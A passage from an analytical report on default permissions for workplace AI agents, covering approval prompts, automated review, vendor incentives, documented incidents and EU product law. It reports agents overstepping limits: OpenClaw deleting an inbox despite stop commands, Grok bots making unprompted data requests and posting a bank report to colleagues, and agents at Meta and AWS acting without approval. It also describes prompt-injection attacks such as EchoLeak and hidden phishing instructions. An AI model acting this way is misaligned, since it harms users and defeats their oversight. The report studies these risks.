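People who were asked to approve each action blocked 60% of the unrequested ones, far more than the 13.6% of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers refused. Some of the actions they let through were fairly harmless. Of the 34 people in this group, 30 let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, but only seven let it post publicly that the user was travelling. Excluding the airport call, the group blocked 68% of unrequested actions.

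Several differences could explain the better result. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, participants saw only 18 of them, and more than a third concerned actions nobody had requested. In an ordinary office, unrequested actions would be much rarer and the prompts would continue for months. The experiment used no real accounts or money, so it shares some of the weaknesses of Anthropic's.

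Seeing fewer prompts didn't make Yan's participants more careful. In the second group, the software asked about all seven unrequested actions but skipped the prompts for eight harmless ones. People in this group blocked slightly fewer unrequested actions than those who saw every prompt, though the difference could be due to chance. Letting people write their own rules helped even less. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions that the agent asked about. All three groups reported feeling strongly in control, so feeling in control is a poor guide to how well a setting protects a customer.

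Participants who approved every action took 142 seconds in all, or about eight seconds per action. At that pace, an employee whose agent asks before sending each of 30 emails a day would spend roughly 16 hours a year on approvals. Many companies might accept that if employees kept reading the prompts, but employees would probably stop reading them after the first few thousand.

Some satisfied users of auto mode still want to approve messages themselves. Vorwerck interviewed a manager at the healthcare company Garner Health who uses auto mode in every session but has set it not to approve Slack messages or emails. An engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, uses it for all his own coding but checks Claude's reviews of colleagues' code before they go out. Anthropic chose these customers to promote auto mode, so the customers had little reason to exaggerate its limits. Their caution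 is a reason to seek separate evidence on email before vendors extend a default tested on code to office work.

### Fewer and better prompts

Anthropic compared auto mode with Claude Code's existing approval prompts. If those prompts were too frequent and hard to understand, automated review could be a big improvement without being the best alternative. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a survey of 21 research papers and open-source systems, finds that commercial agents tend to offer AI-based review as the only alternative to constant requests. It argues for combining controls that users can set easily with rules that ordinary software enforces the same way every time.

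Poor approval prompts can also lead people to turn the prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 user reports about agents and files and found that problems with human review contributed to 105. In 80 of the reports, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt did not tell them enough to judge what would happen. For example, a prompt may show a short command that runs a long script without showing what the script does.

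Researchers have proposed several ways to improve approval:

- **Show the result.** *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that most approval prompts in products show only a command on a single line. A comparison of a file before and after a change is more informative. Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspected such comparisons were less likely to approve four kinds of sensitive action without close review, though they may simply have been more careful people.
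- **Ask less often.** According to *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), once a reviewer is overloaded, extra requests use up the attention that a dangerous action will need. Asking more often can then make a system less safe.
- **Let people change the action.** Amazon's Bedrock Agents can ask for simple confirmation or hand control to a person, who can correct details before the agent continues. An employee could fix a wrong address instead of having to reject the whole email.
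- **Keep permissions narrow.** Yan suggests that repeated approvals could lead the agent to propose a limited rule, such as allowing messages to one recipient while still asking about new ones. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because people may just be tired of answering.

Fewer prompts alone would probably not be enough. Suppose an agent takes 100 actions, one of them dangerous, and software picks the ten riskiest for a person to check. If the software includes the dangerous action 90% of the time and the person catches 17% of the dangerous actions she sees, as Anthropic's testers did early in their sessions, the system stops only about 15% of dangerous actions. If clearer prompts raised her detection rate to 60%, the system would stop 54%, still below the 89% that auto mode achieved in its own test.

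Automated review could also work alongside human approval. OpenAI (2026) says it lets its own staff's Codex agents take low-risk actions freely but requires approval for unfamiliar internet addresses. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. A workplace agent could similarly send routine meeting invitations without asking but require approval before emailing a file to someone new.

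Few researchers have tested how well such combinations catch harmful actions, especially over weeks of use. Existing approval prompts perform poorly, which supports replacing them but doesn't show that a vendor without competitive pressure would have chosen automated review over improving the prompts.

### Publishing a rival's worse score

Trajectory Labs ran the comparison of Claude Code with Codex in Anthropic's August announcement. It tested both products' resistance to prompt injection in 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen, running each scenario ten times per model. Outside the test, a successful attack could have leaked sensitive data or led to fraud.

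| Product and model | Attacks that succeeded with automated review | Attacks that succeeded in full-access mode |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code with Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 | 0% | 0.09% on average |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.83% | 19.03% |

Anthropic's models did much better, mainly because they resisted almost every attack even in full-access mode, which left auto mode very little to block. In Codex, where the model was more vulnerable, Auto-review reduced successful attacks by about 70%. Anthropic says the results measure the underlying models, not all the safeguards a customer might have. The test had no comparison group in which people approved actions, so it cannot show whether removing approval prompts makes prompt injection more likely to succeed.

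Some of Trajectory Labs' choices favoured OpenAI. It had developed the attacks against an older Claude model, and it ran GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest reasoning setting but the Claude models at a lower one. But it also used its own browser connection, which left out the protections in both companies' browser extensions. The published score may already have been out of date, because OpenAI had since updated Auto-review.

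The difference is also less precise than it would be with 720 independent attempts, because attempts at the same scenario are related. The 42 successful attacks on Codex could have come from as few as five scenarios. Finding no successful attacks in 72 scenarios is also statistically consistent with Claude being vulnerable in about 4% of similar ones. Willison asked for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's result, and within three weeks he reported that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had found an attack that worked against auto mode. A perfect score on a fixed set of attacks therefore does not mean that an agent is safe from new ones.

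OpenAI does not appear to have responded publicly to the comparison. It had already been improving Auto-review, so later improvements may not be a response to losing this test.

Despite its limits, the comparison gives buyers information they usually lack. Vendors often test prompt injection in different ways, and VentureBeat warns that this makes quick comparisons of their published results unreliable. If customers start choosing agents partly by their scores on a common test, vendors will have a stronger incentive to make their agents resist attacks. Economic theory predicts this kind of competition on safety when buyers can see a risk.

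The test is also marketing. Anthropic chose and paid the tester, an arrangement Anderson found unsatisfactory for other security products. OpenAI could commission a test that suited its own product, and buyers would then have two tests with different winners.

Competition over one score could also lead vendors to neglect risks that the score doesn't measure. A vendor could have the best score on prompt injection while its agent often sent files to the wrong client, and buyers comparing published scores would not notice.

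## Incidents, and whether vendors tightened defaults afterwards

An agent can send private information to the wrong place even when no attacker is involved. None of six documented workplace cases from 2025 and 2026 appears to have led the vendor to tighten its defaults, although a vendor has an obvious reason to tighten a default that causes such an accident.

### A bank report in the company Slack

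Shane Mac, the chief executive of a software company, used Grok Bot to set up a personal "CFO" agent that would report on his bank accounts each month. *Your team's AI assistants are already signed in to work* (Heaton, 2026) gives the fullest account. Mac gave the agent read-only access and wanted it to report privately in "My Personal Exec Team", a chat he shared with his agents. On its first run, around October 1, the agent instead posted the report in his company's "Exec-team" Slack channel, where colleagues could see his balance, his savings and his biggest expenses. *Man Says He Was Mortified* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that the bot offered to delete the post when Mac complained, but by then his head of product had read it.

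Read-only access to the bank didn't prevent the leak, because the bot posted through a different connection, the work Slack account that Mac had connected to one of his agents. *Use the computer and apps*, by Grok Bot's maker SpaceXSI (called SpaceXAI until that autumn), explains that every bot a user runs can use any app the user connects, and that the Slack app posts as the user. *Grok Bot leaks CEO’s bank data across company Slack* (Ancell, 2026) attributes the leak to the bots sharing one cloud computer, which *Introducing Grok Bot* (SpaceXAI, 2026) had presented as an advantage at the August launch. But giving each bot its own computer would probably not have been enough, since SpaceXSI stores app logins elsewhere and lets all of a user's bots use them.

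Mac chose to connect both accounts, and the two groups had confusingly similar names. But SpaceXSI, not Mac, chose to let his finance bot use Slack, and it made that choice for every user. Its *Grok Bot for teams and enterprises* recommends a separate user account for any work that needs its own credentials. The default was therefore mainly at fault, although a more reliable model might have picked the right channel anyway.

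Mac bore the harm himself. In August, Elon Musk had urged another user to connect a bank account, promising "If Grok Bot messes up, we will make you whole", according to Benzinga's *Elon Musk Just Made a Wild Promise to User* (2026). A vendor that kept such a promise would bear more of the harm its agent caused, which in the toy model makes a permissive default less profitable. But a reply on social media is much less binding than a contract, and money can't undo the disclosure of a bank balance to colleagues.

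Mac disconnected his Google, calendar, banking and payment accounts. SpaceXSI does not appear to have changed the default, and its documentation from late November still describes the same sharing. SpaceXSI's *Approvals, security, and privacy* warns users not to treat separate bots as a security boundary. The warning may predate the incident.

The same product has a stricter rule for email. When a bot writes an email from its own address during a scheduled routine, the email stays a draft until the user presses Send. If Slack posts worked that way, Mac would have seen his report before his colleagues did. For most other actions, an automated review determines whether approval is needed, and SpaceXSI states that most of these actions run without approval.

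### Requests while nobody was talking to the bot

On November 2, a month after Mac's report went astray, SpaceXSI's *Introducing Grok Bot 1.0* (2026) announced bots that "take on work without being asked". NewCore, which sells software for controlling agents' access, had given Grok Bot to some of its staff. According to Heaton, two bots made 31 requests over five days to read calendars, email, Slack and other tools while nobody was talking to them. Some requests came while the owner's laptop was shut, and none appeared in the bots' chat histories. One owner had turned down a morning check-in four times but, as with Microsoft's built-in Teams agents, saying no prevented less than the user might have expected.

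The bots obtained no data, because NewCore required the owner's approval for every request and nobody gave it. At the same rate, a company with 1,000 such bots would have about 3,100 unattended requests a day, though two bots are far too few to establish a rate.

SpaceXSI told NewCore that these background check-ins were a feature. On November 12 it added a switch that lets administrators turn them off, but left the check-ins on by default. NewCore published its findings five days later, and outlets including Ubergizmo covered them (*A Bug Or A Feature?*, 2026). The threat of publication may have sped up the switch's release, as it sped up software patches in research by Arora and colleagues. Administrators could still miss the switch, because SpaceXSI's guide, last updated on November 12, does not mention it.

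Employees can often connect an agent like this to their work accounts without asking anyone. Microsoft's default settings let users allow an outside app to read their mailbox, according to company documentation that Heaton cites. This permissive default extends to other companies' agents, which counts against the prediction that platform owners keep rivals out. However, the setting covers apps of every kind, so Microsoft may not have chosen it with agents in mind.

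### Files that too many people could open

Microsoft 365 Copilot shows employees only what they already have permission to see. In many companies, employees have access to far more than anyone intended, because somebody shared a site with the whole company or nobody has reviewed a group's access for years. Before Copilot, an employee had to know a file existed or spend hours looking for it. Michael Bargury, co-founder of the security company Zenity, argues in John (2026), *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke*, that companies relied on this effort to deter curious employees, and that agents don't get tired or frustrated.

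The TikTok sketch in which Copilot tells an employee about her own layoff is fiction. Bargury reports many real cases of agents revealing important information to employees who should not have had it, but he doesn't name any, and Zenity sells protection against the problem. Better evidence that oversharing is common comes from Microsoft, which calls it one of the most frequent risks when companies introduce Copilot and has no reason to exaggerate it.

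Customers set the file permissions, and Microsoft chose to have Copilot search everything those permissions allow. Both contribute to the harm, which falls on the employer and the people named in the files. Microsoft has responded mainly with advice, publishing a guide to cleaning up permissions. Since 2024 it has also offered an optional setting, Restricted SharePoint Search, which limits company-wide search to sites an administrator has chosen.

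A tighter default might limit Copilot's search to files that an employee had already opened or received from a colleague. Copilot would then miss many useful documents, and a competitor's assistant that found them would look better in a trial. Competition therefore gives Microsoft a reason to keep the default broad, although a monopolist would also want its assistant to find useful documents.

### Software flaws

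EchoLeak was a flaw in Copilot that the security company Aim Security reported to Microsoft in January 2025. An outsider could email hidden instructions to an employee. When the employee later asked Copilot a related question, Copilot could read the email along with internal files and send some of the files' contents to the outsider, without the employee clicking on anything. According to John, researchers called it the first known "zero-click" attack on an AI agent. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers before Aim Security published the details in June, and said no customers had been affected.

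Copilot's defaults determined how much the flaw could expose, because they let it read strangers' emails alongside confidential files, but the flaw itself was not a failure of defaults, since no setting was supposed to allow it. Microsoft fixed the flaw and left that combined access in place. Attackers have kept trying similar methods. Heaton describes research by the security company Barracuda into phishing emails with text that only software can read. One contained instructions for an AI assistant to add a fake priority task to change a supplier's bank details.

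In February 2026 Microsoft acknowledged that a coding error had let Copilot Chat summarise emails labelled confidential in users' own Sent Items and Drafts folders. Some companies had tightened the default with policies to prevent this, but the software failed to apply them. The harm was probably small, since users were reading summaries of their own emails. Microsoft said it had fixed the problem.

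Flaws can also expose many people at once. Dent (2026) reports in *A Grok vibe-coding agent leaked sensitive SpaceXSI data* that a flaw in Grok Build, SpaceXSI's coding agent, let data leak from thousands of users, including SpaceXSI itself. Loose defaults may therefore account for only a modest part of the harm agents cause.

### Mistakes by users and employers

In February 2026 Summer Yue, an AI alignment researcher at Meta, asked an OpenClaw agent to suggest what to delete from her inbox, but to do nothing until she agreed. It started deleting her messages and ignored the commands to stop that she sent from her phone, so she had to run to the computer to stop it. By her account, the inbox was so large that the software condensed the conversation to save space and lost her instruction to wait.

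Yue relied on a typed instruction to restrain the agent, and the model lost track of it. An approval prompt enforced by ordinary software would still have worked. The damage resulted partly from her choice to give the agent her real inbox after it had worked well on a small test one, and partly from OpenClaw's permissive default, with minimal guardrails that did nothing to limit the harm.

OpenClaw is an open-source project, so Yue had no supplier to complain to, and no change in its defaults appears to be a response to her case. Other companies were advertising safer alternatives within weeks, but they had reason to do so even without her case, because OpenClaw's lack of guardrails was already well known.

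Companies make similar mistakes with agents they run themselves. Axios reports that an in-house agent at Meta posted advice on an internal forum without an employee's approval. When someone followed the advice, employees gained access to sensitive company and customer information, though Meta found no evidence that anyone looked at it. At Amazon Web Services, someone misconfigured an agent's permissions, and the agent deleted and rebuilt a live system, causing a 13-hour outage. Amazon later said it had introduced mandatory peer review for access to live systems.

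Neither company was trying to win its own employees as customers, so agents can end up with too much freedom even without competition between vendors. Amazon's response suggests that an organisation may tighten its rules more readily when it suffers the damage itself. Each incident is a single case, and the count below excludes them because neither clearly involved a vendor's default.

### Counting the responses

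| Incident | What allowed it | Who bore the harm | Vendor's response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok Bot posts bank balances | Default: all of a user's bots share connections | The user | Advice |
| Grok Bot reads unprompted | Default: background check-ins are on | Nobody, because NewCore blocked the requests | New optional control |
| Copilot finds overshared files | Default search combined with customers' loose file permissions | Employers and people named in the files | Advice |
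| EchoLeak | Software flaw, made worse by broad data access | No known victim | Repair |
| Copilot summarises confidential emails | Software flaw that overrode customers' settings | Employers, with no reported loss | Repair |
| OpenClaw deletes an inbox | User's choice and a permissive default | The user | None known |

None of the six incidents led to a tighter default. One led to a new optional control, two led to fixes, two led only to advice, and one had no known response. Oversharing is counted under advice. It would move to optional controls if Restricted SharePoint Search counted as a response, but Microsoft introduced that feature before the period in question.

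Six incidents are too few to prove much. Even if they were a random sample, finding no tighter defaults would be compatible with vendors tightening them after as many as 46% of incidents. That figure rises to 60% without the two software flaws, where a repair was the natural response. The sample isn't random, though. Three cases involve Copilot and two involve Grok Bot, so the table mostly describes how two companies behave.

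The pattern fits the earlier evidence on software patches. Microsoft fixed flaws that somebody could demonstrate, and both companies left broad access in place. SpaceXSI was trying to catch up in office agents, so its behaviour also matches the prediction that newcomers are the most permissive. But Microsoft, which owns a leading workplace platform, kept its default too. It may be under similar pressure, since John describes the company as betting heavily on Copilot to regain ground in AI. Or both companies may think that agents with less access would be much less useful.

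### Which incidents become public

A company whose agent leaks a client's contract has good reasons to keep quiet, including the risk of lawsuits and of losing other clients. Mac and Yue told their own stories, and both lost mainly their own privacy or email. Suppose agents cause 500 accidents a year that hurt only their users and 500 that hurt outsiders. If people publicise 2% of the first kind and 0.2% of the second, the public hears about ten accidents that hurt users and one that hurt outsiders. Harm to outsiders would look rare even though it made up half the total, which would hide the externality that gives vendors and their customers a reason to accept too much risk.

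Security researchers distort the record in the other direction, because they publish flaws with no known victims, such as EchoLeak and those NewCore found. Publishing them is useful, but the number of reports depends on how hard researchers look as well as on how dangerous agents are. Many of the people describing these risks also sell a remedy. NewCore and Zenity sell controls for agents, and Heaton's consultancy reviews companies' AI tools.

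When a conservative default prevents an accident, there is almost no record of it. If an approval prompt makes an employee notice a wrong address, she corrects it and the vendor never hears about it, but the vendor does hear from the colleague who finds the prompts annoying. Customer feedback will therefore make conservative defaults look worse than they are, whether or not the vendor has competitors.

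Vendors' responses are also hard to observe, because a company can tighten a setting without announcing it, perhaps to avoid admitting that the old one was unsafe. Some of the six incidents may have led to changes that nobody outside the vendor linked to the incident.

### Recall, which Microsoft changed before release

Microsoft once tightened a default before it had harmed any customer. On May 20, 2024, it announced Recall, a Windows feature that would save an image of the user's screen every few seconds so that users could later search for anything they had seen. Recall was to be on by default on Copilot+ PCs, a new line of computers going on sale on June 18. Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher and former Microsoft employee, found that Recall stored the text from these images unencrypted, where malicious software on the computer could read it.

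Eighteen days after the announcement, on June 7, Microsoft made Recall opt-in. It also added encryption and required users to confirm their identity before searching the images. A week later it withdrew Recall from the June launch. Recall was still opt-in when it reached the general public in April 2025.

People could easily understand the problem with Recall, which photographs everything on a computer's screen, without having heard of prompt injection. The people at risk were also the ones deciding whether to buy the computer. Microsoft was also under unusual pressure over security. In April 2024 a US government review board blamed the company's failures for a break-in to officials' email, and in early May its chief executive, Satya Nadella, told staff to put security ahead of other priorities.

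Timing probably helped too, because no customer relied on Recall yet, so turning it off by default disrupted nobody's work. SpaceXSI would have found it harder to separate its bots' connections in October, because some users' bots already depended on them. Zoom did remove its hidden web server after release, but the change only added one click for users.

Microsoft tightened Recall's default even though it was promoting the feature as a reason to buy a Copilot+ PC and comparing those computers directly with Apple's laptops. A vendor in a competitive market can therefore give up a selling point when buyers can see the risk. However, Recall is a single case, and it stands out partly because Microsoft changed the default.

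## Where one vendor's defaults differ by customer, country and rival

Vendors often give the same agent different defaults for different customers, which makes it possible to compare incentives while the technology stays the same. The comparisons are imperfect because a bank differs from a freelancer in many ways besides how easily it could switch to a rival vendor.

### Anthropic's smaller and larger customers

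When Anthropic made automated review the default in Claude Code in August 2026, it planned to leave Enterprise customers on approval prompts for about another month so their administrators could review the change. The same delay applied to companies that use Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services.

Enterprise customers probably got automated review as their default six to eight weeks after customers on smaller plans. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, Enterprise sessions still started with approval prompts on September 23. Anthropic now lists automated review as the starting mode on every plan from version 2.1.283 of Claude Code, and its release log includes later versions by October 6. The email that Anthropic promised Enterprise administrators in late October concerned its other apps, for which it does not appear to have announced a date.

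Many customers may have missed the change. Ganglani (2026), in *Claude Code 2.0 New Rules*, called it "the default almost nobody caught" and warned that it might have loosened a team's safety settings without anyone's approval. This is a little unfair, since Anthropic announced the plan in August and shows a notice the first time the new default starts a session in auto mode. But the developer sees that notice, not the administrator responsible for the policy.

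Enterprise customers therefore mainly got more time before the switch. Team administrators had one week after the announcement, while Enterprise administrators had nearly seven weeks or more. Both could use the same settings to keep approval prompts or turn auto mode off entirely.

Organisations that use Claude's configuration for HIPAA, the American health privacy law, got a lasting exception and still start with approval prompts. Their developers can switch to auto mode or full-access mode unless an administrator prevents it. The exception depends on the kind of data a customer handles, so a small clinic on an Enterprise plan can have it and a large retailer may not.

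Anthropic's other changes do not follow a simple order from small customers to large ones:

| Change in 2026 | Pro and Max (individuals) | Team | Enterprise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Automated review by default in Claude Code | August 14 | August 14 | Probably late September or early October |
| Automated review by default in most other Claude apps | Late October | Late October | No date announced |
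| Chat merged with Cowork | From September 16 | December 1 | October 23 |
| Default for memory in Cowork, as of early September | On | Off | Off |

Enterprise customers got the version of Claude that merges Cowork and chat more than five weeks before Team customers. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork and chat come together for Enterprise* (2026) tells administrators that they can control access by role. For memory, however, organisations of any size got the conservative default, according to an early September copy of Anthropic's *Release notes*. Anthropic later removed the sentence about this default from the notes, so the current default is unclear.

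If rivalry were the main cause of these differences, customers who could leave easily should have been given looser defaults and kept them. The August change fits this explanation, because individuals pay by the month and can leave easily. But Enterprise customers had the same default in Claude Code within two months, and small teams waited longest for the merged version.

The delay makes most sense as time for consultation. A company may have told its auditors that a person approves every command, and it would need time to change that policy even if the new setting is safer. Caution is a less likely reason because, in Anthropic's own experiment, automated review stopped far more dangerous commands than people did. If that result holds in real work, the delay left Enterprise customers with the weaker check for longer.

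Anthropic also had practical reasons for going slowly. It had to work with its cloud partners, and starting with smaller customers limits the damage if a new feature fails. Customers on the Enterprise plan aren't necessarily large companies, because since February any organisation has been able to buy the plan on Anthropic's website without talking to a salesperson.

Enterprise customers still have finer control. Anthropic says their administrators have been able since May to choose which connectors, and which tools within a connector, each role can use. A hospital could let its billing staff's agents read a shared mailbox but not send from it. A large buyer that never sets those controls gets much the same agent as everyone else.

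OpenAI's defaults also differ by plan, but only for availability. In its guide to workspace agents, OpenAI says they were off at launch for Enterprise but gives no default for the cheaper Business plan. This suggests, but does not confirm, that they were on for Business customers. The approval default is the same on both plans, so any extra caution OpenAI took with large customers applied only to who got the agent.

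### Why Copilot Cowork shipped switched off

Microsoft's *Copilot Cowork is now generally available* (2026) lists Cowork's "off by default" setting under cost management, next to spending limits and usage alerts, rather than among the security features. Microsoft also launched Cowork before its data loss prevention controls, which stop sensitive information from leaving a company, were ready for it. If Microsoft had kept Cowork off mainly out of caution, it would probably have waited for those controls.

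Metered pricing gives a vendor a good reason to ship an agent switched off. Microsoft charges pay-as-you-go customers one cent per credit. Suppose a long task uses 300 credits, or $3, and 1,000 employees each run two such tasks a day. After 20 working days the company would owe $120,000. If Microsoft had turned Cowork on without asking, many customers would have disputed the bill. With a flat fee, the same use would have cost the customer nothing extra.

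Microsoft kept two of its other agents, Researcher and Analyst, available even where administrators had turned agents off. Both are included in the flat monthly Copilot fee, whereas Cowork costs extra. All three agents have the same vendor, customers and workplace platform, but they differ in more than price. Cowork sends email and edits files, while Researcher and Analyst mainly gather information and write reports, so Microsoft could have considered Cowork riskier as well as more expensive.

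Cowork's history also suggests that billing mattered. In the preview, when Microsoft did not charge for use, Cowork was on by default for eligible organisations outside the EU, according to Microsoft's *Copilot Cowork now available in Frontier* (2026). Microsoft changed the default to off when it began charging. But organisations had to join the preview programme first, so these customers had already asked for early features.

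Users can still put pressure on administrators. A reply in the Microsoft forum thread *Cannot Access Cowork* explains that employees can find Cowork and request it, but only a billing policy authorises paid use. Companies in the preview had to set up billing by July 1 to keep their access, according to *Cowork in Frontier*, a Microsoft notice copied on the website of the IT services company itelio. An administrator facing that deadline might have approved the spending without reviewing what the agent could do.

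Once billing is on, metering can instead give the vendor a reason to let an agent read more and stop less often, because both bring in more money. Spending limits and price competition restrain this. Microsoft advertises its Cowork as 30–40% cheaper per prompt than Anthropic's Cowork, based on 125 runs by Microsoft staff. A customer comparing prices would notice the extra charge if an agent searched a whole mailbox to find one date.

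A spending limit can also act as a crude safety limit, since it would stop an agent stuck in an endless loop. It would do little to stop an agent from emailing a contract to the wrong client, because sending that email might cost only a few cents.

Billing doesn't explain all of Microsoft's conservative defaults. According to itelio's *(Updated) Copilot Cowork generally available today*, Cowork's ability to operate a web browser was a separate preview feature, off until an administrator enabled it. The customers offered this feature had already agreed to pay by use, so Microsoft probably had another reason to leave it off. One likely reason is the risk of prompt injection, because a browser exposes an agent to text from strangers.

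### Different defaults in Europe

Two of Microsoft's defaults were more conservative in Europe, and Microsoft explained only one. It turned the Cowork preview off for EU customers because of its EU Data Boundary, a contractual promise to store and process European business customers' data within Europe. Cowork depended on Anthropic as a subprocessor, a company that handles customer data on Microsoft's behalf. Sending European data to Anthropic's models would presumably have taken some of it outside the boundary.

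This reason concerns where data goes rather than what the agent may do with it. A French company that enabled Cowork got the same agent as an American company, with the same approval prompts before it sent email or moved files. The conservative default protected the company from breaking its own data rules but gave it no extra protection against a misdirected email.

Microsoft also exempts the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) from automatic installation of the Copilot app. Microsoft gives no reason in its notice, but competition law is a plausible one, because the European Commission had spent years investigating how Microsoft distributed Teams with its Office applications. Microsoft first published the installation notice on September 12, 2025, the day the Commission accepted its promises in the Teams case. Those promises don't mention Copilot, so the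 date may be a coincidence. Still, Microsoft had just settled a case about bundling, which gave it good reason not to start installing a second product alongside Office in the same countries.

Google's "smart features" are also off by default in Europe and Japan. In all these cases, the defaults differ in who gets a feature or what data it uses, but not in whether an agent asks before acting.

Microsoft and Google face largely the same rivals in Europe as in America, so competition probably doesn't explain the regional differences. European buyers may care more about privacy, which could explain part of them, but a difference that follows a legal border exactly is more likely to come from law or contracts. The comparison shows that vendors can ship conservative defaults in a competitive market, and that they don't necessarily extend those defaults to countries where nothing requires them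 to.

### Two EU laws on unsafe products

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, could affect what agents do as well as where they are available. It sets security requirements for digital products, and its main duties apply from December 11, 2027. Manufacturers will have to supply products with a "secure by default configuration" where their risk assessment makes this relevant, and let users reset a product to its original state. They can agree otherwise with a business customer only for a product tailor-made for that customer. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

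The Act doesn't define a secure default for an agent. A regulator might decide that an agent should ask before sending a file to a stranger, but Anthropic could cite its own experiment to argue that approval prompts are the less secure choice. The law could end up favouring defaults with fewer prompts if vendors had evidence for them. A vendor that cited only convenience would find it harder to justify widening an agent's access.

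The Act covers installed software and any cloud processing by the manufacturer that the software needs to perform one of its functions. Claude Code, Codex's command-line program and the Copilot app fit that description. The Act generally doesn't cover agents that people use only through a web browser. Slackbot's status is less clear, because it runs on Slack's servers but people also use it through Slack's installed app.

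Most of the Act's duties apply to a product on sale before December 2027 only if the manufacturer later modifies it substantially. Vendors update their agents almost daily, and they may argue for years about which update counts as a substantial modification.

The new Product Liability Directive deals with compensation after harm has occurred. It applies to products that companies put on the market from December 9, 2026, and national laws have to put it into effect. It replaces rules from 1985, which left people unsure whether software counted as a product at all. The new directive covers software explicitly, including AI systems and services that run in the cloud. It makes several other changes that matter for agents:

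- A manufacturer can be liable for a defect that its own later update caused. Changing a default overnight could therefore create liability, even if the original product was safe.
- Courts can order a company to disclose evidence. They can presume that a product was defective if the company refuses, or if technical complexity makes the defect excessively difficult to prove.
- Companies can't use a contract to exclude their liability to an injured person.

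For office agents, however, the directive covers only a small part of the likely harm. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property or loss of data. The directive excludes property used exclusively for work and data used for professional purposes. An employee might have a claim against the vendor if an agent wiped her family photos from a laptop. But a client whose contract the agent emailed to a competitor would have no claim under this law, because the client is a company and its loss is financial.

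The directive doesn't cover Shane Mac's case either, because a loss of privacy alone isn't grounds for a claim. Someone in his position in Europe would have to rely on data protection law or a contract.

| | Cyber Resilience Act | New Product Liability Directive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Applies from | December 11, 2027, for most duties | December 9, 2026, for new products |
| Agents installed on a computer | Covered | Covered |
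| Agents people use only in a browser | Generally not covered | Covered |
| Free open-source agents supplied non-commercially | Generally not covered | Not covered |
| Who acts against the vendor | National authorities | Individuals who suffer certain kinds of harm |

The last of these categories includes OpenClaw if nobody supplies it commercially. A company that sold a product built on OpenClaw would be responsible for that product. Neither law would help much in a case like Summer Yue's deleted emails.

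In the toy model's terms, the directive raises the vendor's share of the harm for lost family photos but barely changes it for leaked business files, which are the more likely accident at work. The Cyber Resilience Act could have more influence on approval and credentials, because an authority can act without waiting for an injured person to sue. It also applies to rival vendors, so a vendor that adopts a stricter default to comply doesn't lose customers to a competitor that kept the looser one.

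### Slack's limits on outside apps

Defaults can also depend on who made the agent. In May 2025 Salesforce changed Slack's terms to bar outside companies' apps from copying messages in bulk or keeping long-term indexes of them, even if the customer agreed. Slack also limited new commercial apps outside its Marketplace, its directory of reviewed apps, to one request a minute, each returning at most 15 messages. At that rate, an app would take about 230 days to read 5 million channel messages.

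The change hurt companies such as Glean, which sells a tool that searches all of a customer's applications. Such a tool usually builds an index in advance so that it can rank Slack messages, documents and emails in one list of results. Glean told customers that the new rules would limit how they could use their own data.

Rob Seaman, Slack's chief product officer, gave TechTarget a security reason. People join and leave private channels, and an outside app has to keep up with those changes. If an employee leaves a channel about a planned merger at noon, but a search tool updates its copy of the permissions only at midnight, the tool could spend 12 hours showing her messages that Slack would hide. Seaman also said Slack wanted to vet apps before giving them access, and that protecting customers' data was Slack's job.

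The risk is real, and Slack kept sharing data with Marketplace connectors from Box and Microsoft, which have their own search products. A company that only wanted to shut out rivals would probably have excluded Microsoft.

But the restriction only partly addresses the stated risk. Limiting how many messages an app can read reduces how much it could expose, but doesn't make its permissions more up to date. Slack kept much higher limits for apps that customers build for their own use, although it hasn't reviewed those apps and their permissions can also be out of date. Slack could instead have required every app to check permissions whenever someone searches. It does let outside assistants search this way, but separate live searches make it harder to rank results from many applications together.

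The timing also helped Slack commercially. In the same interview, TechTarget reported that Slack was adding its own search across a customer's applications, including Microsoft Teams, Google Drive and Box. Slack was therefore asking other vendors for access to their data while limiting access to its own. Seaman acknowledged pushback from partners and some customers, but said customers supported the change once Slack explained it.

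Slack probably had both security and commercial reasons for the rule. Vetting apps and requiring current permissions would make sense even if Slack had no search product to sell. A ban on indexes that applies even when a customer wants one and accepts the risk is much harder to defend on security grounds.

The defaults are therefore conservative for outside agents and permissive for Slackbot, as expected in theory from a platform owner that sells its own agent. This does not necessarily make customers safer, because some will respond by giving Slackbot more work.

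### Microsoft's tools for blocking OpenClaw

Microsoft gave administrators a way to find and block the open-source agent OpenClaw. itelio's *Microsoft Agent 365 becomes generally available (GA)*, a copy of a Microsoft notice from spring 2026, describes a page that lists the Windows computers running OpenClaw, and policies administrators can then apply to block common ways of starting it. Microsoft offered this to customers in its preview programme who also had a licence for Intune, its device management product.

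Microsoft's security case is stronger than Slack's. OpenClaw can act on everything its user can reach, employees can install it without asking, and Yue's experience showed what it could do to an inbox. The restriction is also optional, and since Microsoft doesn't block OpenClaw by default, a company that wants its staff to use it doesn't have to do anything.

Microsoft still has something to gain. It sells Cowork, which does some of the same work as OpenClaw, the only agent the notice names. It also earns money from the protection, because the network controls that detect unapproved AI tools and filter out prompt injection require a paid Agent 365 licence. Similar pages for Microsoft's own agents and those of paying rivals would be good evidence that it was acting on risk. A policy that blocked every agent except Microsoft's would be evidence against this.

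Open Markets Institute's *Who Do AI Agents Work For?* presents a report by Sally Hubbard, who argues that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon are building agents into products that already dominate their markets. She wants policymakers to stop such companies from using their control over distribution to shut out rivals, and to require that agents and other products work together. Her argument is about what these companies could do, so it is not evidence of Slack's or Microsoft's motives in these two cases.

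### The Teams case and duties to let rivals in

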